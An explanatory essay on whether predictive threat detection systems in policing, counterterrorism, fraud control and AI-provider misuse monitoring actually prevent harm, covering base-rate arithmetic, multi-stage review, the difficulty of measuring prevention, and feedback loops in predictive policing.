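# Do predictive threat detection systems prevent harm? The evidence from policing, counterterrorism, fraud control and AI misuse monitoring

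## What these systems do and what it means to prevent harm

A predictive threat detection system uses data to identify people, places, transactions or accounts as likely sources of future harm, so that someone can act before it happens. Police forces use such systems to decide where to patrol, security agencies to look for terrorists, banks to stop stolen cards, and AI companies to find customers who want help with violence or fraud. The idea predates the software. When Jerry Ratcliffe, now at Temple University, joined the police some 40 years ago, sergeants sent extra officers wherever they thought crime was likely, as he recalled at the workshop behind *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a publication of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Computers made these predictions systematic and let organisations apply them to millions of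 cases. It is much harder to establish whether the systems reduce harm than whether their predictions are accurate.

### Four settings

Most police forecasts concern places. Ratcliffe's definition of predictive policing, in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), includes both forecasting crime hot spots from past data and expecting that officers sent there will deter or detect crime. One early tool borrowed its method from seismology. Certain property crimes tend to set off similar crimes nearby, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks, and the software mapped where to expect them. Other forecasts concern people. Operation LASER, a programme in Los Angeles, gave people points for things like an arrest with a handgun or gang membership, and officers received pictures and details of those with the highest scores.

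Counterterrorism agencies analyse records in bulk. An analyst might start from a known extremist's phone number, search call records for everyone in contact with it, and pass the most suspicious numbers to investigators. Fraud scoring is the most routine of the four. A bank's software compares each card payment with the customer's habits and declines those that look suspicious. Insurers and benefits agencies screen claims in a similar way before paying them.

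The newest setting is AI misuse monitoring, in which an AI provider scans use of its own models for people trying to cause harm. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly threatened, in a chat with Anthropic's model Claude, to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic reported the chat, and deputies arrested her at home.

### From prediction to averted harm

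RAND, a US research institute, published a guide to predictive policing in 2013 that describes the work as a loop in which police collect data, analyse it and act on the analysis, and offenders respond, which changes the data for the next round. The same sequence, divided into finer steps, applies in all four settings. A model estimates risk (prediction), the system marks cases above a threshold (flag), a person decides whether the concern is real (human review), someone acts on it (intervention), and a harm that would have happened does not (harm averted). Banks often skip the review because card payments must be processed too quickly for it.

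AI companies generally include human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its automated tools scan content and behaviour, trained staff read flagged conversations in context, and serious violations lead to a ban. A small number of cases are investigated further, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

Each link can fail even when all the earlier ones work. RAND's guide gives an example of a good prediction that makes a useless flag. An analyst who wants the predicted risk area to contain as many future robberies as possible can draw it around the whole city. The forecast is then perfectly accurate, but officers learn nothing from it.

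Review can fail too. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, in June 2025. According to Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They banned the account but decided against referring it to the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Police allege that the same user killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had since loosened its referral criteria and would now report such an account.

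The Chicago police had trouble at the next step, acting on the prediction. Their Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot, but officers received no clear guidance on what to do with a score. The police never made a later version, which was updated more often, part of their operations. A risk of gun violence can rise and pass quickly, so a correct warning has little value if it arrives late or nobody knows how to use it.

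An intervention can go exactly to plan and still not prevent harm. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge account, but the user had a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the user's name became public. A ban also removes only access to a chatbot, and does not detain the person, resolve the grievance or remove any weapons.

### Counting flags and counting harms

Some standard terms make it easier to see where the losses occur. In a made-up example, a company screens 1,000 accounts, and 20 belong to people planning harm.

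| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are real threats: 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real threats, 15 of 64, or about 23%. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. A vendor can advertise a 5% false positive rate even though more than three in four flags are wrong. Precision also falls as the threat gets rarer.

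All of these numbers measure only how the systems flag cases. Prevented harm is harm that would have occurred without the system and did not occur with it, so measuring it also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

Reviewers wrongly clear three of the 15 correct flags. Staff act on the other 12, but too late in two cases. Of the remaining ten people, four would have dropped the plan anyway, a relative would have talked one more out of it, and two move to another company's product and go ahead. The system therefore prevents three harms. Reviewers also read 49 harmless accounts and mistakenly act against a few of them.

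The same calculation as a formula is:

prevented harms = cases × base rate × recall × share upheld at review × share reached in time × share that the intervention really changed

With the figures above, that is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.30, or about three. Because the terms multiply, one low term limits the total even when the others are high. Raising recall to 100% would increase the total only from three to four, while doubling the last term, by choosing interventions that people cannot easily sidestep, would increase it to six. Real systems will have different numbers, but buyers and vendors talk mostly about recall, which may not be the term that reduces the total most.

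### Four claims that sound alike

The company in the example could say that its predictions were accurate, that it detected 15 threats, that it disrupted ten plots, or that it prevented three harms. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

Accuracy is the easiest thing to check, because a researcher needs only old forecasts and the crime records that followed. That may be why it dominates the research on policing. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that his team had reviewed 161 studies of place-based prediction. Of these, 155 looked back at past data and dealt mainly with accuracy, and only six tested an intervention in the field. RAND lists as a myth the belief that accurate predictions automatically bring large falls in crime. Accuracy figures are also less reliable than they look because, as Georgetown University computer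 scientist Elissa Redmiles pointed out at the workshop, police records contain only the crimes that the police know about. If officers stop a predicted burglary, no burglary enters the records and the forecast looks wrong, which is one form of what statisticians call the selective labels problem.

A claim of detection means that a particular flag pointed to a real threat. A claim of disruption means that someone then interrupted what the person was doing, by closing an account, blocking a payment or making an arrest. Disruption may or may not prevent harm. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cluster of accounts that the company banned for promoting a fake think tank, whose material, by OpenAI's own assessment, seemed to have reached fairly small audiences. OpenAI did disrupt the campaign, but it is unclear how much harm there was to prevent.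 In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had flagged the right person and shut the account down, so it could have made the first three claims about that user in the summer of 2025.

### Questions to ask of a prevention claim

The obvious question is whether the harm would have happened at all. The Korean news story *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. He described waiting for her in the car park of a gym and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI, which told investigators in Florida, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight years of probation. His lawyer says he never owned a gun. Most people would probably want the police to step in on those facts without waiting for more. But the guilty plea concerns what he had already done.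 It doesn't establish whether he would have killed her, so any count of "murders prevented" that includes this case is partly a guess.

Whether a system prevented harm also depends on whether something else would have stopped it. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, asked the workshop, "Compared to what?" The alternative to a police forecast is usually a sergeant's hunch. Redmiles cited a study in which ordinary people predicted reoffending about as accurately as an algorithm did. If the old method was nearly as good, the new one deserves credit only for the additional harm it prevents. The same applies when a bank's system flags an odd payment that the customer would have noticed and reported within the hour.

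To credit a system with preventing harm, an evaluator must also show that the flag led to the action. Agencies with many sources of information will often find, after an arrest, that the suspect's name was also in the system. If a neighbour's phone call started the investigation, the flag prevented nothing, even if it was correct. The Florida case is strong on this point because, by the Korean account, the investigation began with OpenAI's report.

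The next question is whether the harm moved elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Harm can move to another place, time, target or tool. Burglars may avoid a patrolled street and work the next one. Fraudsters may switch to a bank with weaker checks, and a banned user may open a new account or run an unmonitored model on a private computer. If patrols cut burglaries by 20 on the patrolled streets but push 12 onto nearby streets, they prevented eight, though an evaluator who counts only the patrolled streets will report 20. Displacement is hard to study because harm tends to move where the system's operator isn't looking. A bank, for example, knows its own losses but little about its competitors'. Displacement is also seldom complete, since moving takes effort and some offenders give up instead.

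Finally, false flags do harm, and a system that prevents some harm can still cause more than it prevents. An innocent customer whose card is declined loses some time, but other mistakes can do far more damage. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, described a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on information about chats in which he had allegedly discussed killing his young son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators saw only the man's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but if it is wrong, a man spent nearly two months in custody because of chat messages. False flags also take up reviewers' time, and police lose the trust of neighbourhoods that they search too often.

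### Which evidence to trust

Very few of the practitioners whom RAND interviewed for its 2013 guide had evaluated their predictions or the actions that followed, so much of the available evidence comes from people who were measuring something other than prevention. The ranking below leaves out probability theory and simulation because they show what any system of a given kind can achieve, but not what a particular one did achieve. It orders the other kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, by how many of the five questions an evaluator could answer with each.

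1. Randomised trials. Researchers decide by lot which places, people or cases get the intervention, as in a Philadelphia experiment on police responses to crime forecasts. The untreated group stands in for the counterfactual, which deals with the first three questions together. Displacement needs extra measurement nearby.
2. Comparison studies. Researchers set treated places or people against similar untreated ones. The logic is the same, but police pick their targets for a reason, and the two groups may have differed from the start.
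3. Random samples and hold-outs. Investigators check a random share of all cases, flagged or not, and so learn the true base rate and recall. In a hold-out they leave a random share of flagged cases alone and watch what happens. A bank can do this with small payments. Nobody can do it with suspected murderers.
4. Official case reviews. Reviewers with access to secret files can trace whether a flag led to an action and whether investigators had another route to the suspect. Whether an attack would have happened remains a matter of judgement.
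5. Audited savings. An outside auditor checks an agency's arithmetic, which still rests on an assumption about what the agency would otherwise have lost.
6. Accuracy checks. These test the prediction and leave all five questions open, apart from some information about the number of false flags.
7. Companies' own reports. A company chooses which flags, bans and referrals to count. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave its total of more than 200 police referrals without the number of arrests that followed or the number of conversations behind them.

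## Why most alarms are false when the harm is rare

In the made-up company above, 2% of accounts belonged to people planning harm, and more than three in four flags were still wrong. Would-be terrorists are far rarer. When a threat is that rare, even a system that seldom misjudges any one person raises many more false alarms than true ones, because it screens so many harmless people. Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy.

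### From counts to a formula

Suppose a security agency screens ten million people, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. Its system has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be extraordinary for software that predicts people's intentions. The system flags 99 of the 100 plotters and 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, which is 99,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 100,098 people flagged are plotters, so the system's precision is about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

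Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer without the counting:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The share of flagged people who are plotters equals the share of all screened people who are plotters and get flagged, divided by the share of all screened people who get flagged, whether plotters or harmless. With the agency's numbers, that is 0.00001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01), or about 0.001.

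The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Before screening, the odds that a given person is a plotter are 1 to 99,999. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 99, so a flag raises the odds to 99 to 99,999, or roughly 1 to 1,010. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes the person about 99 times as likely to be a plotter, but the odds are still low because they started so low.

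Half of the flags are right when the system produces as many true flags as false ones. If recall is high, that requires a false positive rate about as low as the base rate. Here the false positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Better recall hardly helps, because perfect recall would add only one true flag to the 99. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of these people.

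### The argument in computer security and counterterrorism

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a system that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from break-ins, and a single officer who answers the alarms. If the software catches every break-in record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its flags are real. If it catches only 70% of break-in records, 58% of its flags are still real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only around 2% are. Beznosov's (2012) lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, reprint the main calculation. Axelsson concluded that such software is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He also worried that after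 seeing mostly false alarms, the officer would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to check each one.

The best-known version of this argument applied to terrorism is Jonas and Harper's *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). Jonas was an engineer at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Using an example from the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, they noted that a 99% accurate search of nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 would flag about three million people.

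They also argued that nobody should expect 99% accuracy. Card companies build their fraud models from many thousands of known frauds a year. Terrorists carry out one or two major attacks every few years and plan each one differently, so there is almost no data to train a model on. An agency could search for unusual behaviour instead, but terrorists can avoid detection by acting as normally as possible.

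Jonas and Harper also cite a real list. After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He ended up with 1,200 names, and five of them were hijackers. More than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers, even though Asher drew it up when the attackers and their methods were already public. The rate of hijackers on the list was still about 66,000 times the rate in the whole population, although hindsight must account for some of that difference.

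Two years later, a National Research Council committee came to a similar view in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee reasoned that ordinary people often do unusual things, such as travelling somewhere new, withdrawing more cash than usual or phoning a stranger. Adding more kinds of data makes false alarms more likely, because almost everyone is unusual in some combination of ways.

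The committee still thought that data-mining software could help analysts trace a known suspect's contacts, search for patterns seen in earlier plots and decide where to spend their time. It explained that banks do well with similar tools because they have many examples of fraud, soon learn which payments were fraudulent and can clear up a mistake by contacting the customer.

### Adding more stages of review

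A sensible agency would check the flags before sending officers to 100,000 homes. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) complained that the critics had ignored this. Jensen had co-written an earlier study that raised the critics' objection about screening bank transfers for money laundering. He and his colleagues argued that the critics assumed software that treats people as unconnected, answers only yes or no, and runs once. They said a better system would rank people by risk, use the links between them, and fetch more data only on those near the top. In their simulation, this greatly improved accuracy and reduced the amount of data needed in the later stages. The simulation was deliberately simple, and they offered it as neither a defence nor a criticism of any real programme.

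Extra stages can help a great deal. Suppose the agency adds a second and a third stage, each of which recognises 90% of the plotters who reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless people. The table compares these with stages that wrongly flag half of the harmless people because they tend to make the same mistakes as the first stage.

| | Plotters still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Precision |
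|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Second stage, new errors only | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Third stage, new errors only | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Second stage, shared errors | 89 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Third stage, shared errors | 80 | 25,000 | 0.3% |

In the good case, the three checks turn an unusable list into one that investigators could act on, though they miss 20 plotters. In the bad case, they achieve almost nothing. The good case requires the 1% error rate to hold among harmless people whom the first stage has already flagged, and they aren't typical harmless people. A chemistry teacher who buys fertiliser and reads about explosions may set off the software, and a reviewer who sees only those two facts will probably be suspicious as well. The reviewer needs a different kind of information, such as the teacher's job or a conversation with a colleague.

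Reviewers can also copy the software's errors without meaning to. The National Research Council warned that analysts, especially inexperienced ones, may accept the computer's conclusions because it feels safer. Tired reviewers may instead start clearing everything after reading a thousand harmless files for each real one, as Axelsson feared, and then the 90% recall in the table is too high.

A screening system wrongly flags fewer different people over a year if it repeats its mistakes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told the US Congress that screening every American each month at 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify as many as three million people a year. Jensen and colleagues replied that this assumes mostly new mistakes every month, and that the real figure might be as little as a tenth of that. They are probably right, since the things that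 make a person look suspicious in March are usually still there in April. But then the same innocent people will be flagged repeatedly, and running the same software again won't clear them.

So extra stages answer the base-rate argument if each one adds new information. The workload is also manageable if the first check is quick. Checking the agency's 100,098 flags at ten minutes each would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten people. At 20 hours each, it would be a year's work for more than a thousand people.

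### Cheap responses and very large harms

Low precision matters less when acting on a false alarm does little harm. Jonas and Harper themselves gave the example of advertising by post, where more than 90% of the targets usually don't respond and each mistake wastes perhaps a dollar. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), Taipale, who ran a policy research centre, told a US Senate committee that the critics were using the wrong measure. A shop that raises its response rate from 2.5% to 5% halves its cost per customer, even though 95% of people still ignore the letter. Marketers call this improvement over the base rate "lift". Taipale argued that any appreciable lift helps an agency use its staff better, provided that a flag leads only to further screening and never automatically to serious consequences.

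This is a good defence of fraud screening, because a bank can text a customer to confirm a payment, which costs almost nothing and can also stop the fraud. Counterterrorism has no equivalent. An agency can easily check a few more records, but this won't stop a plotter unless it leads to something more intrusive, so the defence depends on the later stages of review. Checking records also intrudes on the people being checked.

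Another reply is that some harms are terrible enough to justify a thousand false flags for each true one. If it costs $1,000 to check a flag properly, the agency spends about $100 million to find 99 plotters, or roughly $1 million for each. Many governments would pay that to stop attacks that could kill dozens of people, so a precision of 0.1% does not by itself make a programme wasteful.

But the result depends heavily on what happens to the other 99,999 people. If the agency detained each of them for a day, innocent people would spend about 274 years in custody. The National Research Council called the "better safe than sorry" argument fallacious because avoiding one missed terrorist always means wronging an enormous number of citizens, not just one. That is a fair warning, but the trade can still be a good one if each wrongly flagged person loses very little.

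A stronger objection is that following up flags takes investigators away from better leads. Jonas and Harper described how the US authorities lost track of two of the future 9/11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom they had already linked to al-Qaeda. In August 2001 the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. It's hard to see how another 100,000 leads would have helped. Any estimate of a flag's value should subtract the harm investigators would have prevented by spending the same time on their best existing lead, which defenders of mass screening seldom do.

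### Searching where the risk is

An agency can also raise the base rate by screening only a group in which plotters are more common. Suppose that 60 of the 100 plotters are among 20,000 people who have been in touch with known extremists. If the agency runs the same system on this group alone, it flags 59 plotters and 199 harmless people, for a precision of 23%. But it never screens the other 40 plotters, so its recall across the whole population falls to 59%.

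The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both would narrow the population being searched. Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections, as in phone-record analysis, and Taipale spoke of searching "risk-adjusted populations". Some harms cluster enough for this to work well, which is partly why Chicago's model of shooting risk was accurate. The National Research Council suggested screening groups of people in contact with each other, because terrorists with big plans tend to work in small cells. Someone with a high score who belongs to no suspicious group is then either harmless or acting alone. The software can't distinguish the two, and this method is most likely to miss lone attackers.

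Taipale also proposed a way around the shortage of examples. Attacks are rare, but the steps leading up to them, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, are much more common, so a model can learn to recognise each step and then look for people who combine several. The idea is reasonable, but a model trained on identity theft will mostly find identity thieves, and few of them are terrorists. The National Research Council saw the same difficulty in widening the definition of a "person of interest" to get more training data, because the model then also flags many more innocent people.

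### Too few events to measure

When the harm is rare, there are also too few events for anyone to measure precisely how well the system works, even if an agency solves the problem of false alarms.

An agency can estimate what share of its flags are false by investigating a sample of them. Recall, the share of real threats that it flags, is much harder to estimate because the agency would have to find the people it missed. According to the National Research Council, analysts can hardly ever be sure that they have missed a terrorist until that person commits a terrorist act.

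The committee recommended checking a random sample of unflagged people, while admitting that the chance of finding anything was remote. By the agency's own figures, its system misses one plotter among about 9.9 million unflagged people. If recall were only 50%, the system would miss 50 plotters, and a thorough investigation of 10,000 unflagged people would still find none of them about 95% of the time. So the agency could investigate all 10,000 and still be unable to tell an excellent system from a poor one.

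Testing the system on known cases doesn't help much when there are only a handful. A system with a true recall of just 55% would correctly flag all five plotters from past investigations about one time in 20. Past cases are also an easier test than future ones, as Asher's list suggests, because the designers know what they are looking for and the next group may do something new. The National Research Council therefore treated success on past attacks as a minimum requirement. Baggage screening is easier to test because passengers often pack forbidden items by accident, and inspectors can open a bag to check the machine's result, plant test items, or open random bags that the machine has cleared.

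The effect on harm is even harder to measure. Suppose a country suffers two major attacks in an average five-year period, about the rate Jonas and Harper had in mind. If attacks occur independently of each other, there is about a 14% chance of five years without an attack even with no screening programme. A government that had started a programme just before such a period would still want to credit it.

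Terrorist attacks are too rare for a practical test of whether a programme prevents them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a programme had halved the number of attacks, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need a period without the programme long enough for about 47 attacks, and an equally long period with it. At two attacks every five years, each period would last more than a century, during which both the terrorists and the software would change. Agencies can instead count things such as flags, investigations and arrests, but these support claims of detection or disruption, not prevention. Even this kind of evaluation was often missing in 2008, when the National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then searching databases for terrorist activity.

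A city with 5,000 burglaries a year records 47 in less than a week. Real policing trials need far more than 47, because crimes cluster and nobody expects a forecast to halve them, but researchers may be able to finish such a trial.

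## How a system's own actions distort the data it learns from

A trial of burglary prediction has enough crimes to count, but researchers count them from police records, which depend partly on where officers patrol. A predictive system influences where they patrol, so its forecasts affect the data behind its next forecasts, creating a feedback loop. A patrol may find more crime and make a place look worse than it is, or it may deter crime and make a correct forecast look wrong.

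### Two districts and one patrol

Suppose Northside and Southside each have 100 street drug deals a month. A patrol working in either district notices ten of them, and nobody else reports any. The old records happen to list 12 deals in Northside and 10 in Southside. Each month, software sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded deals.

| | Northside records | Southside records | Northside's share |
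|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| After month 1 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| After month 2 | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| After month 3 | 42 | 10 | 81% |
| After month 6 | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| After month 12 | 132 | 10 | 93% |

After a year, 93% of recorded drug deals are in Northside, though its true share is still 50%. Every recorded deal took place. But Southside's records would look the same whether it had no deals or no patrol, and the software treats both cases as no deals. An evaluator who checked the forecasts against the records would rate the software as perfectly accurate, because every new recorded deal happened where the software predicted.

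A gentler rule that divided the patrol's time in proportion to the records wouldn't solve the problem. Northside would get 55% of the time and produce about 55% of the new finds, so its share of the records would, on average, stay at 55%. The figure would move back towards 50% only if the patrol ignored the records and divided its time equally.

Police presence in real cities is uneven to begin with. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (2025) found that the time officers spent in a neighbourhood varied with its racial make-up, even after adjusting for violent crime and social conditions.

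### Drug records in Oakland

PredPol, the program that borrowed its method from seismology, is the usual test case. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere, while police record many offences only where officers are present.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To measure drug use without relying on police data, they combined a computer model of the city's population with a 2011 national survey and estimated how many drug users lived in each grid square of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas, as elsewhere.

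Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm mostly picked squares that were already overrepresented in police records of drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

That result shows that the software copied a bias, but it doesn't yet involve a feedback loop. The next simulation added one by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and by adding the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The forecasts then concentrated more and more on the squares officers were already visiting.

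The 20% was an assumption, and no officers patrolled using these forecasts. Critics added that people don't always take drugs at home, and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum answered them in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She argued that home addresses are a reasonable guide because about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. She had chosen drugs because health surveys offer an independent comparison. Her best reply was that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. If officers find extra crime where the software sends them, even a perfectly representative set of records becomes unrepresentative. Her argument depends on that condition, which is much more plausible for drug possession than for burglary.

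### When the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the feedback loop mathematically as draws from an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each in district B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the city's one officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

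Write *a* and *b* for the numbers of red and black balls, and *p* and *q* for the chances that a visit to A or B turns up a crime. The chance that the next new ball is red is then

*ap* ÷ (*ap* + *bq*)

If the districts have equal crime, *p* and *q* cancel, and the chance that the next ball added is red equals red's current share of the urn. New records therefore tend to repeat the existing split, and red's final share depends on the starting balls and on luck. With 12 red balls and 10 black, that share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, although the correct share is a half.

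If a visit finds crime 11% of the time in A and 10% in B, and the officer starts by visiting both equally often, 52.4% of new finds come from A, which matches its share of the crime. But once A has 52.4% of the records, the officer goes there more often, and 54.8% of new finds come from A. The process counts the same small difference repeatedly. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the urn model, the officer ends up going only to the district with more crime, however small the gap.

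That proof describes the very long run. If both districts start with ten records and old records never lose weight, A would typically need billions of finds to reach a 90% share. The loop runs much faster when old records lose weight, as they do in PredPol, because each new find then makes up a larger share of the remaining weight. In a 1,000-day simulation with Oakland's drug figures and this weighting, the urn ended up sending every patrol to the busiest region. Ensign and colleagues compared that region with the second-busiest one, and its drug use justified only 57% of the patrols.

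Reports from residents change the result a lot, since people can phone the police from a district that has no patrol. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for mixed records, assuming that residents' reports match true crime. For the same two Oakland regions, it gives the busiest region these long-run shares:

| Weight on crimes that officers discover | Weight on residents' reports | Busiest region's share of patrols |
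|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% | 57% (correct) |

In this model, a complete runaway happens only when the records consist entirely of what officers find. With an even mix of officers' discoveries and residents' reports, the error is about three percentage points. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, however, its forecasts still didn't settle at the right shares, even with many residents' reports.

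One correction is to discard some of the officers' finds, including a larger share from the places they visit most. If a patrol spends nine months in Northside and one in Southside, it finds 90 drug deals in Northside and 10 in Southside. Dropping 90% of the Northside finds and 10% of the Southside finds leaves nine of each, which matches the true even split. Police could filter their records this way before entering them, without changing the software. In simulations, this brought both an urn model and PredPol to roughly the right shares, though PredPol's forecasts stayed noisy.

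The correction can't help a district that never gets a patrol, because officers find no crimes there to reweight. It also needs records that separate crimes officers find from crimes residents report, and Ensign and colleagues warned that it may fail if the reports are skewed. The model is designed to match patrols to crime and doesn't account for patrols preventing any. A force that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible, and was sure the rates would never change, would do best to keep its officer in the 11% district.

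### Arrests in Los Angeles, and crimes that victims report

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions to test whether predictive policing makes arrests more racially biased. On some days officers received maps made by an algorithm, and on others maps made by police analysts. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day.

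Inside the mapped boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because recorded crime in the boxes also more than doubled and the share of crimes that led to an arrest went from about 10% to 9%. But if officers noticed offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, recorded crime would rise along with arrests, and the ratio would not reveal the extra policing.

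The test also provides little evidence about the feedback loop. The trial lasted between five and eight months in each division and switched between the two kinds of map at random from day to day, so patrols under either one added to the same crime records, and any loop would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues, who had links to PredPol, accept that because the comparison was with human analysts, equal results could mean that both methods were fair or that both were equally biased.

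Most place-based systems forecast crimes that victims report, such as burglary, robbery and car theft, so any feedback loop sends police towards places where residents call them. This agrees with the urn model, in which reports limit the feedback loop.

Data from residents' reports are biased too. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá and removed some of it to match a survey of how often victims in each district went to the police. Forecast hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where victims reported more. The simulation included no patrols, so the error it shows is fixed and doesn't grow as police act on the forecasts. It would still send officers to the wrong places and harm people in high-crime districts who don't trust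 the police enough to call them.

### Evidence from a live system

Almost all the research on these loops uses simulations. The closest thing to a field measurement is *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a working paper on a large, unnamed American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to make the forecasts. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the original set of crimes but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes that they never saw.

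Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%. Calls reporting gunshots roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because residents are more willing to call when police are nearby or because officers heard the shots themselves. Recorded traffic incidents also appeared to rise, since officers mostly create those records by stopping drivers.

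Whether patrols make an area look safer or more dangerous in later forecasts therefore depends on which crimes go into the forecast. PredPol's inputs here included both the serious crimes and the gunshot calls, and the fall in serious crimes was more than five times the rise in gunshot calls. If the software gave each incident similar weight, a patrolled box would usually have looked safer in the next forecast, the reverse of a runaway feedback loop. A forecast built on traffic stops would probably have made the box look more dangerous. Jabri had data on the software's patrol assignments but not on where officers went.

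Jabri's results on race were less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. Both findings could be right, because Jabri compared patrolled places with similar unpatrolled ones, while Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

Taking the software away wouldn't remove the loop either. Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing with Baltimore's crime records in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They found similar loops in traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crime was highest. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing at first, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods,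 unlike in Oakland.

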